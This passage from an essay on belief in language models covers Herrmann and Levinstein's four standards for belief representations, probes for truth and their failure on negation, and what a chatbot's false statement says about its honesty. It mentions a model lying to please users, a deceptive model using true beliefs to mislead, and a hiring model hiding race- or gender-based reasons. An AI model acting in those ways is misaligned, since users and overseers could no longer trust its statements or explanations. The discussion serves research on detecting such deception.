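The first reply assigns the belief to something like a character, and the second assigns it to the network or some lasting part of it. If the second is right and the model lies to please users, an internal signal for the facts should stay the same while the model's answers follow each user's opinion. If the first is right and each session has its own believer, some internal signal of belief should change along with the answers. Lampinen and colleagues found such changes after the chakras conversation, but the signal for general facts held steady, so neither reply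 seems to cover every case.

### Four standards for a belief in the network

Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed standards for deciding whether something inside a network counts as a belief. They had earlier criticized the use of probes to detect lies. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy, but their data contained no sentences with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added such sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

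Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also raise the problem of separating truth from consensus, since on settled facts "true" and "believed by most Westerners" apply to the same statements.

They don't conclude that models lack beliefs. Training rewards a network for predicting text, but tracking the truth could help it do that, just as evolution selected for having descendants and produced brains that often track the truth. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from the training task that predicting tokens is all a model does.

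With people, an economist could measure a belief by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. A chatbot can't collect the money and might not want it. Researchers can, however, read and edit its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there. They set four requirements, each of which a network can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Requirement | What it means | A difficulty |
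|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about subjects the model should know | A record of the consensus is right about the same subjects |
| Coherence | It stays consistent when a sentence is negated, rephrased or joined to another | Another person's beliefs can be consistent too |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across different subjects | Marks and Tegmark found different directions even for plain and negated statements about cities |
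| Use | The model relies on it in deciding what to write | The most general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found didn't improve answers when they moved activations along it |

Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy over reasonableness as their standard because it is easier to test. But a model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about baking cakes at 450°F might be reasonable to believe them and still fail a test of accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially prepared text.

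To test use, they imagine editing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false, then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If the model recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence that it uses the representation as a belief. The test is harder to apply in general, because a deceptive model would also benefit from true beliefs but would use them differently.

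The four requirements don't specify whose belief it is. In the quirky models, a representation of what Alice would answer could meet all four, since she is always right. A fifth requirement could be that the same representation guides the output whoever is speaking. Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, so he accepts 83 as the sum of 41 and 32. If researchers changed the network's record of the sum from 73 to 63, Bob should then accept 73. If the same edit also changed Alice's answer to 63, the record would be guiding both characters, and there would be little reason to call it hers.

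### What a false statement shows about honesty

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a useless painkiller works. What this shows about its honesty depends on what the network models:

| Account | What the false statement shows | When "the model knows better" is justified |
|---|---|---|
| World | The network's record is wrong, or the output doesn't follow it | The record is correct, and the network can use it |
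| Authors | The inferred speaker would say this, perhaps by mistake or as a lie | The network represents this speaker as knowing that the drug is useless |
| Corpus | People often write such sentences about drugs | Never literally, though a different prompt might produce a true answer |

A false statement isn't a lie just because the speaker knows the truth. A novelist who writes a character's false claim knows it is false but deceives nobody, and the same goes for a model that plays Darwin at a user's request. To call the chatbot a liar, we would need evidence that the assistant it portrays knows the drug is useless and is trying to mislead the patient, or that the network has such an aim. If the network has a correct record but portrays an assistant who is sincerely wrong, no character is lying, though the patient still gets bad advice that the system had the information to avoid.

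The remedies also differ. If the record is wrong, the developer needs better training data. If the record is right, more facts may not help, and the developer has to change which character the model portrays or which behavior training rewards.

When a model writes a false statement, a high probability for the opposite statement is weak evidence that the model had the correct information, as the advertisement showed. A correct answer under another prompt, as with Professor Smith, is somewhat better evidence, but it shows only that the model can produce that answer. The model may not have used the information when it wrote the false statement.

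A probe gives better evidence if it works when speakers are wrong and finds the correct answer while the model is writing a false one. The experiments with quirky models largely meet this standard, although the answer the probe finds could still be Alice's. The evidence would be strongest if an edit inside the model also changed the output as predicted. Such evidence also matters when a model has to explain its decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. It could give acceptable reasons for a recommendation it had based on race or gender, and its written answer alone wouldn't reveal that.
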